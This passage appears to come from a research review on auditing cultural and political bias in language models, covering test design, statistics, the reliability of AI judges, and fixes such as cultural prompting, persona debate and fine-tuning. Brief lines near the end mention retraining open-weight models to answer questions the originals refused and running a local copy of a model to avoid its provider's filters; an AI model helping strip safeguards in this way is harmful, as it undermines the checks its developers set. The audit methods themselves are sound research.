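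3. Translate the questions and have native speakers check them, including for words that take sides. A question about the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, becomes one about the Diaoyu Islands in Chinese, so a different answer may be a response to the name.
4. Put every question to every model in every language and from every location. Eight models, two languages, two locations, 60 questions and five runs make 9,600 answers.
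5. Record the exact model version and whether the answers came from the app or the programming interface. Keep web search either on or off throughout, and use accounts with no saved memories or instructions. Test all the languages on each day, so that an update to the model can't affect only one of them.
6. Ask each question several times, each time in a new chat, because recommendations in particular vary between runs.
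7. Code the answers, which means sorting them into categories, without knowing which model wrote them. Give refusals and deflections their own categories, and read brand names in context, since some are also ordinary words.
8. Analyse the results with a method chosen in advance, so that nobody can pick the one that gives the most striking result.

### Why not translate an existing test?

Translating a well-known English test takes less work than writing a new one, but the translation covers the same subjects as the original. For example, a stereotype test written for Americans is unlikely to cover Japanese regional dialects.

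For *JUBAKU* (Shiotani, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026), six native speakers of Japanese wrote short conversations, each with a stereotyped reply and a neutral one. In one conversation, a student asks what to say to a white exchange student who is joining the class. The stereotyped reply suggests a greeting in English, although nothing indicates that the newcomer speaks it, while the neutral reply suggests one in Japanese.

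Nine models picked the neutral reply 23% of the time on average, ranging from 13% to 33%. Guessing would give 50%, and Japanese people scored 91%. On three tests adapted from English, the same models typically scored from just over 50% to more than 80%. The paper calls all nine models Japanese, but three are versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and two are retrained Llama models.

The low scores partly reflect how the researchers selected the questions. They tried each one on GPT-4o, rewrote it up to three times if GPT-4o chose the neutral reply, and kept only the questions it eventually got wrong. In the exchange-student example, the neutral reply originally added that the greeting would help the newcomer remember the student's name. GPT-4o switched to the stereotyped reply after the writer removed that remark, so it may simply have preferred the reply that looked more helpful.

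The 23% therefore doesn't estimate how often models stereotype people in ordinary use. The gap between the scores also doesn't measure how much translation misses, because the tests adapted from English didn't go through the same selection. The content of the questions is the better argument for writing tests locally, since a translator working from an American test would probably never come up with the exchange student.

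A test of stereotypes should also be paired with a test of local knowledge, because a model that has learned to assume nothing about a country could do well on the first and badly on the second. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?*, measured both in Japanese and found that methods for reducing bias lowered accuracy on cultural common sense by up to 75%.

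### Knowing a custom and noticing it

Models often know about a custom but fail to mention it when it matters. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests for this failure in ten countries. An OpenAI research model searched the web for taboos, customs and laws, and two native speakers per country ranked the suggestions to select 20. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote requests in which the user is about to break one of these norms without realising it. The native speakers selected five requests for each norm, making 100 per country. In a Turkish example, the user asks about something else and mentions in passing a plan to throw away bread, which many people in Türkiye consider disrespectful.

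Ten leading models recognised the problem 83.2% of the time on average when it was the subject of a short question, but only 49.9% of the time when it was a detail in a longer request. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 did about equally well on the short questions, at 84.9% and 83.9%, but on the longer requests GPT-5.4 scored 64.4% and Grok 25.4%. A test that used only short questions would not have shown this difference. The longer requests differ from the short questions in several ways, so the drop doesn't have a single clear cause.

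The models detected the most details in the American requests (69.5%) and the fewest in the Indian (37.7%) and Turkish ones (38.5%). Each country was tested in only one language, so India's low score could reflect poor knowledge of India or poor Hindi. Choi and colleagues also tried English prompts for seven countries, including India. Switching to English changed the scores by at most about six points, so the prompt language probably explains little of the gap between India and the United States. The Indian norms may also have been more obscure than the American ones.

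Models built for a particular country did worse than the leading models. The best of these 27, Korea's EXAONE, detected 30% of the Korean details, compared with 75% for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 came second among the ten leading models, with 72.7%, but it may have had an advantage because it wrote the requests.

Choosing between forced-choice and open questions involves a similar problem. JUBAKU's two-way choice is easy to score, but a model may never write either reply on its own. A forced choice can also exaggerate a preference, as it did with Qwen's preference for China. Open answers avoid both problems, but somebody has to interpret them. An auditor can base the main result on open answers and ask some of the same questions as forced choices to check whether the results agree.

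### How many runs are enough?

Suppose an assistant recommends a Norwegian supplier in all six runs of a question. The usual formula for the 95% range around a share p from n runs is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 1, the square root is zero, so the range runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that six runs leave no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns against using this formula for small tests. In the paper's simulations, the formula's 95% ranges contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions.

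The Clopper–Pearson method gives a more honest answer. If the true rate is r, the chance of six hits in six runs is r⁶. A 95% range leaves out 2.5% at each end, so its lower limit is the rate for which

r⁶ = 0.025, which gives r = 0.54

An assistant that names a Norwegian supplier only 54% of the time could therefore still name one six times in a row. Bowyer and colleagues consider the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives this lower limit of 54%, slightly too cautious. They prefer the Wilson and Bayesian intervals, which put the limit at 61% and 59%. With the Clopper–Pearson method, the assistant would have to name a Norwegian supplier about 35 times in a row to raise the limit to 90%.

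More runs are the only remedy when the claim is about one question. For a claim about a whole subject, it's usually better to add questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all the similar questions that somebody might have asked. For the second kind of claim, the variance of an average score is

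V = B / Q + W / (Q × R)

where Q is the number of questions, R is the number of runs of each, B is the variance between questions and W is the variance between runs of the same question. Suppose B is 0.10, W is 0.12 and the auditor can afford 600 answers. Asking 100 questions six times gives a standard error (the square root of V) of 3.5 percentage points. Asking 300 questions twice gives 2.3 points, because the first term shrinks while the second stays the same.

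The balance between B and W varies from test to test. In a NIST example, models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems. On one set, their answers to a repeated question were more consistent, but their scores varied more between questions. A small pilot can show which kind of variation is larger before the auditor pays for the full test.

### How much do answers vary anyway?

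A trivial change in wording can also make two answers differ, so an audit should measure how much answers vary when nothing important has changed. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) included such a check in a test of whether models judge the same act differently depending on which country commits it. The study swapped the names of the aggressor and the target in 61 scenarios about violations of international law, such as war crimes. Half of the 32 pairs of countries were in conflict or political tension, such as Russia and Ukraine. The other half were controls, either fictional or with no notable recent conflict.

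Seven open-weight models analysed the scenarios in English, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored the inconsistency between each pair of answers from 0 to 15. All seven were less consistent about countries in conflict or tension than about the controls. The gap ranged from 0.50 points for Google's Gemma 4 to 2.11 for the smaller of two Qwen3.5 models.

The controls greatly change how some scores should be interpreted. OpenAI's smaller GPT-OSS model scored 4.53 on the countries in conflict or tension, which would look like strong bias without the controls. It scored 3.75 on the controls, so most of its inconsistency had nothing to do with politics. Rewording the opening sentence also caused inconsistency. On average, swapping the countries added 1.24 points to this inconsistency for the pairs in conflict or tension, and 0.57 points for the controls.

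### Refusals aren't neutral answers

The larger GPT-OSS model had the lowest score on the politically sensitive pairs, 2.87, partly because it often refused both versions of a scenario. Refusing both is even-handed, but it doesn't help the user. The smaller Qwen3.5 model had the highest score, 4.96. In 22.3% of these pairs, it rejected the scenario for only one of the two countries, for example as factually wrong. Excluding the pairs with refusals or rejected scenarios lowered its score to 3.27. The 4.96 reflects what a user would encounter, while the 3.27 reflects the slant of the analysis when the model provides it.

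Coding refusals as neutral can hide a slant completely. In this invented example, each model answers 100 questions about a government:

| | Favourable | Unfavourable | Balanced | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Model B | 45 | 25 | 30 | 0 |

If refusals count as neutral, models A and B both have 20 more favourable answers than unfavourable ones per 100 questions. Among the answers they gave, the difference is 40 percentage points for A and 20 for B.

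Leaving out the refusals isn't enough either, because A may have answered only the easy questions. The auditor should report the refusal rate separately and compare the two models on the questions that both answered.

### How reliable are AI judges?

Few auditors can pay people to read 9,600 answers, so they often have a model grade them, though that model may itself be skewed. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a guide from government testing bodies in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes automatic grading as increasingly central to comparisons of AI systems.

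Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, had eight judge models score the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. On a scale from 1 to 5, average scores differed by up to about half a point between languages. Scores were highest in Hindi and Hebrew and near the lowest in Italian, French and Spanish. The judges tended to give higher scores in languages with less text on the web. Two newer judges showed the same pattern, and for one of them, Qwen3 (32 billion weights), the gap reached 1.28 points on questions about safety.

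The usual check on a judge misses this problem. It tests whether the judge can pick the better of two answers in the same language, which these judges could mostly do more than 90% of the time. But a judge that adds half a point to every Hindi answer will still put the Hindi answers in the right order. Having a judge compare answers in different languages doesn't solve the problem either. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports that, when the question wasn't in English, some judges almost always chose the English answer and others almost always chose the one in the question's language.

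An auditor can measure the judge's skew by having it score the same texts in both languages. If a judge gives an assistant's answers an average of 4.1 in Hindi and 3.5 in English, but also scores the same texts 0.5 higher in Hindi, only 0.1 of the 0.6-point gap comes from the answers. The auditor can also translate all the answers into one language before judging, as Waight and colleagues did for their human readers, although translation can change the tone.

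Two people should also label each answer in a random sample from each combination of model origin and language, without seeing the judge's verdict. The agreement between them gives a standard for the judge. In Abboud and colleagues' study, two annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 with each other on a random sample, and Claude, the judge, had 0.69 with them. Cohen's kappa has the same scale as Fleiss's kappa. On the full set of 50 pairs, half of them chosen because they were hard to judge, the annotators had 0.75 with each other and Claude had 0.50 with them. Hiding the countries' names from Claude barely changed its scores, so it doesn't seem to have favoured particular countries.

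An AI judge's scores can correlate well with people's scores and still be consistently too high or too low in a given language. *M-GATE* (2026) reports that a panel of three AI judges agreed with people about equally well in languages with a lot of training text and languages with little (correlations of 0.77 to 0.80). This doesn't contradict Zhou and colleagues, because adding half a point to every Hindi score leaves the correlation within Hindi unchanged. The auditor therefore also needs the average difference between the judge's scores and people's scores in each language.

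*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found particularly weak agreement between AI judges on cultural sensitivity. Asking a narrower question may help. In *XL-SafetyBench*, the judge only had to decide whether an answer recognised one known problem, and its agreement with people had a kappa of 0.75. That comparison covered seven of the benchmark's ten countries and did not include Türkiye, which had one of the lowest scores.

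Many researchers don't validate AI judges in the languages where validation is most needed. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 studies that used AI judges across several languages or in languages with few resources. Eight of them reported no comparison with human labels or other reference answers. In another study, researchers built a judge for five languages but compared its judgments with people's only in English.

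### Separating origin from language

Once the answers have labels, the auditor can estimate how much of a difference comes from the model's origin and how much from the language. Suppose these shares of answers about China's government are favourable (the numbers are invented):

| | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| American model | 40% | 55% |
| Chinese model | 50% | 70% |

Switching to Chinese adds 15 points for the American model and 20 for the Chinese one, so the average language effect is 17.5 points. The Chinese model is 10 points more favourable in English and 15 in Chinese, so the average origin effect is 12.5 points. The interaction is the difference between the two language effects, 20 − 15 = 5 points, so switching to Chinese affects the Chinese model more.

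A regression estimates the same three effects from the individual answers:

y = b₀ + b₁O + b₂L + b₃(O × L) + q + m

Here y is 100 for a favourable answer and 0 for any other. O is −½ for an American model and +½ for a Chinese one, and L is −½ for English and +½ for Chinese. In the example, b₀ is the overall average of 53.75, b₁ is 12.5, b₂ is 17.5 and b₃ is 5. For the Chinese model in Chinese, the prediction is 53.75 + 6.25 + 8.75 + 1.25 = 70.

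Many researchers code the categories as 0 and 1 instead. With American models and English as 0, the same data would give an origin effect of 10 and a language effect of 15. Both are correct, but the first applies only to English and the second only to the American model. A paper should therefore state how it coded the categories.

The term q accounts for questions that get more favourable answers than others from every model. The term m accounts for differences between models of the same origin. Without m, the regression would treat 1,000 answers from DeepSeek as 1,000 independent pieces of evidence about Chinese models. With only one model from each country, as in the table, the regression cannot separate m from the origin effect. A fuller regression would also let the language effect vary between models and questions, and add a term for location.

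For yes-or-no outcomes, NIST demonstrates a related method, the generalised linear mixed model, which typically works with odds instead of percentage points. The choice of scale can reverse an interaction. If one model's rate of favourable answers rises from 50% to 65% and another's rises from 80% to 90%, the first gains more percentage points, but its odds rise by a factor of 1.86, compared with 2.25 for the second. An auditor who reports an interaction should check whether it holds on both scales.

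### Eight models are a small sample

Thousands of answers can't make up for a shortage of models. Suppose an auditor compares four American models with four Chinese ones, and all four Chinese models are more favourable to China than any of the American ones. There are

8! / (4! × 4!) = 70

ways to divide eight models into two labelled groups of four. If origin made no difference, each division would be equally likely, and only one would put the four most favourable models in the Chinese group. The smallest possible p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if origin has no effect, is therefore 1 in 70, or about 0.014. If the auditor would have counted a gap in either direction, it is 1 in 35. With two models from each country, there are only six divisions, so even a perfect split would occur by chance one time in six. Ten against ten, as in Haslett and colleagues' study, allows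 184,756.

*XL-SafetyBench* provides an example of this limit. In the test with English prompts, models noticed more in the local language for all three European countries, and more in English for the other four. Choi and colleagues report a p-value of 0.029, which is the lowest this comparison could have produced, because there are 35 ways to choose three countries out of seven and 1/35 is about 0.029. They sensibly call the pattern only suggestive.

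Language effects are easier to establish because every model answers in both languages and can be compared with itself. If language made no difference, each model would be equally likely to shift in either direction. With eight models, a shift by all of them in the predicted direction would have a p-value of 1/2⁸, or 1 in 256.

These calculations also assume that the models are independent. Two sizes of Qwen share a developer and much of their training, so they provide less evidence than two models from different companies.

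### Developers' own tests

Companies also test their models for local knowledge. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test of 2,278 questions about Indian culture and everyday life in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. OpenAI worked with 261 Indian experts, including journalists, scholars and a Tamil poet, who wrote the questions in those languages instead of translating them from English. For each question, they also wrote an ideal answer and a list of points that a good answer should include or avoid. A grading model checks each open-ended answer against the list, and the score is the weighted share of points that the answer meets.

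This approach avoids the narrow subjects of translated tests and the artificial format of multiple choice. But the grader is a model working in 12 languages, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't report how often the grader agrees with the experts.

OpenAI also kept only questions that most of its own strongest models had failed. The company acknowledges that this could put its models at a disadvantage against competitors'. It warns against ranking languages by their scores, because each language has different questions. A lower score in Odia than in Hindi could mean that the Odia experts wrote harder questions. The company intends the test mainly for tracking progress within one family of models.

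IndQA tests knowledge rather than political slant. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias in late 2025, and Anthropic's uses pairs of matching prompts, much like *Poli-Bias*. Abboud and colleagues argue that such tests often overlook subtle differences in language and argument, such as calling one country's attack a "security operation" and another's an "invasion".

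## How far can prompting and further training correct the skew?

An audit can show that a model leans towards one country's answers, but correcting this requires deciding what the answers should be. Researchers and companies disagree about that, so whether a correction counts as a success depends on which standard is used.

### What should the answers match?

One aim is to match the model's advice to the people around the user. Someone in Nairobi who asks how to turn down a wedding invitation needs advice that will work on relatives there. But *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) points out that values vary within a country by age and social position, and that a model matched to one population is, by the same measure, mismatched to the others. If a model bases its advice on the national average, members of minorities receive the majority's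 view. *NORMCRAFT* (2026), which presents a system for generating local norms, warns that guidance based on such norms can also turn a common practice into an obligation. Its remedy is to let users contest a norm or decline advice that relies on it.

Another aim is to treat users equally by giving everyone the same answer. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) notes that uniform behaviour is desirable where safety is at stake. But a single answer has to follow somebody's standard, even if nobody chose it, and studies of models' values find that the values are uniform and follow those of Western societies.

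For *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro how acceptable 150 everyday scenarios were, such as flirting or reading a newspaper in different situations. When the prompt named no country, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. These default answers reflected the models' estimates of American norms more than the views of real Americans, whose answers ranked only between 4th and 24th closest out of 90 societies.

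A compromise is to keep facts fixed and adapt the rest. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) allows localisation to change a model's language or tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires an omission, ChatGPT is supposed to tell the user what type of information is missing and why. OpenAI is piloting a localised version for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum.

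The objection to this compromise is that people also dispute what counts as a fact. Japan and China each present their ownership of the Senkaku or Diaoyu Islands as a fact, and someone has to judge which arguments deserve space in a "balanced" account of the dispute. The compromise still seems the most workable aim for an assistant used in many countries, because most questions about dates, laws and medicines aren't disputed in this way.

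### Telling the model which country to answer for

Cultural prompting is the easiest correction, since it takes one sentence. The best-known early result comes from Tao and colleagues' 2024 study of GPT models in *PNAS Nexus*. According to Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, naming a country brought the later GPT versions closer to survey answers in 71% to 81% of countries, but didn't remove the Western default.

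Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, tested newer models with a survey by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. Its 24 questions produce scores on six dimensions, such as individualism and long-term orientation. Each model completed the survey 20 times in each condition. In one condition, the instructions told it that it was "an average person from China". The researchers then added up the gaps between the model's scores and China's:

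D = Σ |model's score on dimension i − China's score on dimension i|

They called a total of up to 90 (15 points per dimension) a strong match and a total of up to 120 a soft one. These are the distances from China:

| Model | English | English, told to be Chinese | Chinese | Chinese, told to be Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 128 | 161 | 228 | 230 |
| GPT-4o | 216 | 115 | 186 | 122 |
| GPT-4.1 | 240 | 161 | 89 | 93 |
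| GPT-5 | 223 | 164 | 213 | 149 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 299 | 177 | 234 | 243 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 245 | 171 | 196 | 222 |

Only GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 ever came within the threshold of 120 points from China. Luther and Brown conclude that GPT-5 and the DeepSeek models couldn't adapt to China, but in English the instruction moved all three much closer to it. DeepSeek-V3 still missed the threshold because it had started much further away, although its distance fell by 122 points, more than GPT-4o's. In Chinese, the same instruction moved both DeepSeek models slightly further from China, and GPT-4.1 did best with no instruction.

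The exact distances should be treated with caution because the formulas multiply differences between answers by 25 to 40. If a model's average answer to one question shifts by one point on the five-point scale, a whole dimension can move by 40 points. The main pattern still seems stable. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), Luther and Brown repeated the English tests with 50 completed surveys per condition, and the five models included in both studies stayed within 25 points of their earlier distances from China.

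That second study covered eight models and six countries. Cultural prompting reduced the total distance for seven of the models. DeepSeek-V3.1's fell 24%, from 1,037 to 792, and GPT-5's fell 14%, from 1,174 to 1,006. Llama 3.1's rose from 699 to 962.

When Luther and Brown told the models to answer as an average French person, all eight gave answers closer to the American scores than to the French ones. The models may treat France as one more Western country. GPT-5 had a similar problem when told to be Iranian, giving answers 203 points from Iran's scores but only 84 from China's. When told to be Chinese, it was 181 points from China's scores. With so many combinations, the closer match with China could be luck, but the distance from Iran shows that the instruction didn't produce Iranian answers.

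Eriksson and colleagues ran a tougher test, using ratings of ordinary behaviour from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. They named each society and asked the models to predict its average ratings. The predicted differences between societies were less than half as large as the real ones. The models were also poor at predicting which societies would be more accepting, with average correlations of only 0.23 to 0.33 for a given scenario. The models did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences in the first two.

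Asking in the local language helped a little. In a smaller test with 16 societies, it removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall in variation, depending on the model. But some of the added variation didn't match real differences between the societies. Algerians and Saudis answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, and none of the four models reproduced that difference in either English or Arabic.

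These results agree with the 20-model study of moral values, in which a Chinese persona closed only a small part of the gap. Naming a country in the prompt usually shifts a model's answers in roughly the right direction, but not nearly far enough to match those of the people who live there.

### From local to stereotyped

Naming a country in the prompt can bring out local knowledge that writing in the country's language doesn't. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is. It answered orange, as an American might. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green.

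They measured this difference in seven models, using two-choice questions about Turkey, Russia, France and Bangladesh:

Gap = (accuracy in English with "I live in [country]") − (accuracy in the local language with no country named)

The gap was usually above 10 percentage points and reached 68 for a small multilingual model in Bengali. Larger models tended to have smaller gaps. Adding one local word, such as the name of a dish or currency, removed much of the gap even when the prompt didn't name the country.

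When Veselovsky and colleagues had the models write 30 versions of each of 24 stories, with and without the country in the prompt, naming the country made the versions more alike, and an AI judge rated them as more stereotyped. The loss of variety was small. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, Google's Gemma 2 (9 billion weights) rose from 0.337 to 0.368, and GPT-4o rose only from 0.317 to 0.324, which could be chance.

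Exaggeration is another sign of stereotyping. In Luther and Brown's first study, GPT-5 scored 85 for individualism in English and −6 when told to be Chinese, on a scale meant to run from 0 to 100. This seems to contradict the finding that models make societies look too similar. Models may exaggerate the difference in individualism because it is a famous contrast between China and the West, but understate differences that few people write about, such as where it is rude to read a newspaper. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

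Veselovsky and colleagues also found a way to localise answers without mentioning the country. They averaged a model's internal numbers over prompts that named it and over prompts that didn't, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a list of numbers, v, which they added to the model's internal state h as it wrote:

h_new = h + αv

Here α sets the strength of the push. The resulting stories kept their variety and were less stereotyped than those from cultural prompting. The method needs access to a model's internals, so an ordinary user of a closed assistant can't apply it.

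### Debate between cultural personas

Tan and colleagues, who found that switching GPT-4o to Chinese mostly replaced a Western lean with an East Asian one, tried to remove the lean instead of redirecting it. Their multi-agent cultural debate uses one model in several roles:

1. The model answers the question five times, each time as a different person: an urban planner in Amsterdam, a computer science student in Guangzhou, a health worker in Nairobi, a caterer in Amman and an engineer in Chennai.
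2. Each persona reads the other four answers and revises its own, looking for common ground while keeping what is distinctive.
3. The model combines the five revised answers into one reply.

For GPT-4o in English, the share of answers that showed no cultural lean rose from 47.6% to 57.6% when averaged over eight AI judges, and from 69% to 86% when a panel of judges voted. The gains in Chinese were smaller, from 52.8% to 59.4% on average and from 77% to 83% by vote.

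Tan and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. One judge passed 80% of the answers from the full method, 59% of those produced without the personas and 53% of those produced without the second step. Adding another round of revision to the full method lowered the pass rate to 64%, possibly because the answers lost too much detail.

The vote may make the method look better than it is, because GPT-4o played all the judges, each with a cultural persona much like the debaters', and a tie counted as no lean. The researchers ran each test only once because of the expense. The method is also expensive to use, since each reply takes 11 calls to the model (five personas times two rounds, plus the summary) instead of one. That may be acceptable for a page that a company publishes once, but hardly for every chat message.

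None of the five personas is Latin American, and one woman in Amsterdam represents the whole West. A reply that balances five regions also isn't always useful. A Jordanian who asks what to cook for guests may just want a good recipe for mansaf.

Debate can also serve the opposite aim, getting one country's norms right. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two models discussed a social situation and then agreed on a verdict. Accuracy improved in 20 of 21 settings when they only debated, and in 14 of 21 when they could also choose to reconsider alone. Models with 7 to 9 billion weights became about as accurate as one with 27 billion.

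### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Prompting leaves a model's weights unchanged. In a September 2026 study, Czolgowski and Iyasele tried changing the weights of three open-weight models: Google's Gemma 3 (12 billion weights), Poland's Bielik (11 billion) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (4 billion). The models answered a World Values Survey question, "How important is God in your life?", on a scale from 1 to 10. They answered 100 times as each of 63 personas, which combined a country, sex, age group and level of education.

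The researchers wanted to compare the whole spread of answers and not just the average, so they used the Wasserstein distance. It measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another, where work is the share of answers moved times the distance they move. On a ten-point scale this comes to

W = (1/9) × Σ |F_people(k) − F_model(k)|, for k = 1 to 9

where F(k) is the share of answers at k or below. Dividing by 9 makes the largest possible distance 1. Suppose half of a group answers 1 and the other half answers 10, while the model always answers 5. For k from 1 to 4, F is 0.5 for the people and 0 for the model. For k from 5 to 9, it is 0.5 and 1. All nine differences are 0.5, so W is 0.5. The averages, 5.5 and 5, would have made the model look almost perfect.

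Before any fine-tuning, the average distances were:

| Model | Chinese personas | Slovak personas | American personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik (Poland) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma 3 (US) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3 (China) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

No model was closest to its own country, and Qwen was furthest from China. Even when given a Chinese persona, Qwen usually answered 7 or 8, though 52% of real Chinese respondents chose 1. This is good evidence against the simple idea that models reflect the values of the country that built them, but it comes from one question about religion. Slovak data also replaced Polish data, because this wave of the survey didn't cover Poland, and Qwen was by far the smallest model. The other two models' low figures for China don't show that they understand it especially well, because the Chinese answers cluster at one end of the scale, which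 makes them easier to imitate than the American answers, which cluster at both ends.

Czolgowski and Iyasele then fine-tuned Bielik and Qwen, each on the five personas it had matched worst. They didn't fine-tune Gemma, because the software they ran it on gave no access to its weights. They used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Training took less than 15 minutes per model. The training examples came from survey questions unrelated to religion, so any improvement on the God question had to carry over from other subjects.

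Bielik's five personas, all American, improved by 16.8% on average. Slovak personas, whose real answers are similar to Americans', improved by 10.4%. But Chinese personas got 50.2% worse, and the five worst matches, previously all American, were now all older Chinese people. Bielik had apparently learned to give God a higher rating regardless of persona.

The 50% increase makes the change look larger than it is, because the Chinese distances were small to begin with. They rose by 0.077 on average, to about 0.25, which is still a slightly closer match than Bielik's with Americans. The change across all 58 personas outside the training set wasn't statistically reliable, so an overall test would not have detected the damage.

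Fine-tuning Qwen on five Chinese personas failed: results got worse for four of them, while results for American personas improved by 13.5%. Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that the model was too small or that its earlier post-training made it hard to change, but they can't tell which.

The choice of examples may also limit this method. Each example gave only the most common answer in a group, so the model learned the majority's view and nothing about those who disagreed. Training a separate set of added weights for each group would at least keep one group's correction from interfering with another's. Czolgowski and Iyasele mention an earlier project, OpinionGPT, that trained eleven such sets and let users choose a perspective.

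### Local documents and local training data

Retrieval-augmented generation lets a model look up local knowledge it lacks. It works like the web search in many assistants, but it can draw on a chosen collection of documents. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Processing in Large Language Models* (2025) applies this method to archives of the Hakka, a Chinese-speaking minority with its own language and customs.

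Retrieval improves knowledge of facts more clearly than it improves writing. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (2025) reports that web search raised models' scores on multiple-choice questions about culture, but human raters saw no improvement in the text the models wrote. Models using search also did badly on a test of avoiding stereotypes, probably because many web pages present stereotypes as fact. Retrieval also depends on the collection searched, which can itself be skewed. In two databases built to supply cultural knowledge, 19% and 25% of the entries were about the United States.

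More local post-training data would address the loss of cultural content after pretraining that Cohere's researchers found, but little is available. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* cites an audit of more than 1,800 datasets in which African and South American creators accounted for less than 0.2%.

New training data should come from local people, not just be written in their language. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe an experiment by Jinnai in which a model trained on Japanese moral norms in English did better than one trained on Western norms in Japanese. But *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) warns that preferences collected in English may not match those people express in their own language, such as Spanish in Chile or Hebrew in Israel. It also notes that someone could use its method to tailor persuasion to a region.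 A country can go further and build its own model, though such models don't always beat larger foreign ones, even at home.

Developers have also retrained some open-weight models to answer political questions that the originals refused.

Disclosing training sources would make the causes of skewed answers easier to find, though it wouldn't change the answers. Without it, Waight and colleagues could only infer that American companies had trained on Chinese state media. Outsiders would need to search the training text itself and the example answers used in fine-tuning. A list of websites wouldn't be enough, because the state's wording appears mostly on ordinary sites. OpenAI makes no promise about training data in its localisation policy.

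### What users and deployers can do now

The simplest step is to give the model the relevant local facts. A freelancer in Oslo who writes in English can mention in the prompt that the business pays Norwegian VAT. This is probably safer than telling the model to answer as a Norwegian, which encourages it to guess what Norwegians are like. These facts won't help if the model knows little about Norwegian accounting or refuses to answer.

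Asking in two languages can reveal a skew that neither answer shows alone. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, models judged the same case of depression as more severe in English than in Chinese, and were more likely to recommend a therapist. A bilingual user who sees both answers has reason to check further, but can't tell from them which is right. Matching answers don't rule out a skew, because both may follow the same American default.

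Asking a model from another country helps with political questions, since an American model will usually answer questions that a Chinese one refuses. It helps less with moral questions, on which Chinese and American models lean the same way. When shopping, users can ask which local suppliers the answer left out, then check prices and delivery themselves.

Companies that build products on a model can put the user's country in the hidden instructions. They should ask users for their country instead of guessing it from their language, and let them change the setting or switch it off. They can also have local people choose the documents available for retrieval. If they use a Chinese model, they can run a downloaded copy to avoid its provider's filters, though any restrictions in the weights will remain.

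After any such change, the deployer should repeat the audit and report results for each group separately, because the damage to Bielik's Chinese personas didn't show in its overall figures. Even this can't protect groups with too few survey respondents. Czolgowski and Iyasele had to drop 9 of their 72 planned personas because each matched fewer than ten people in the survey.
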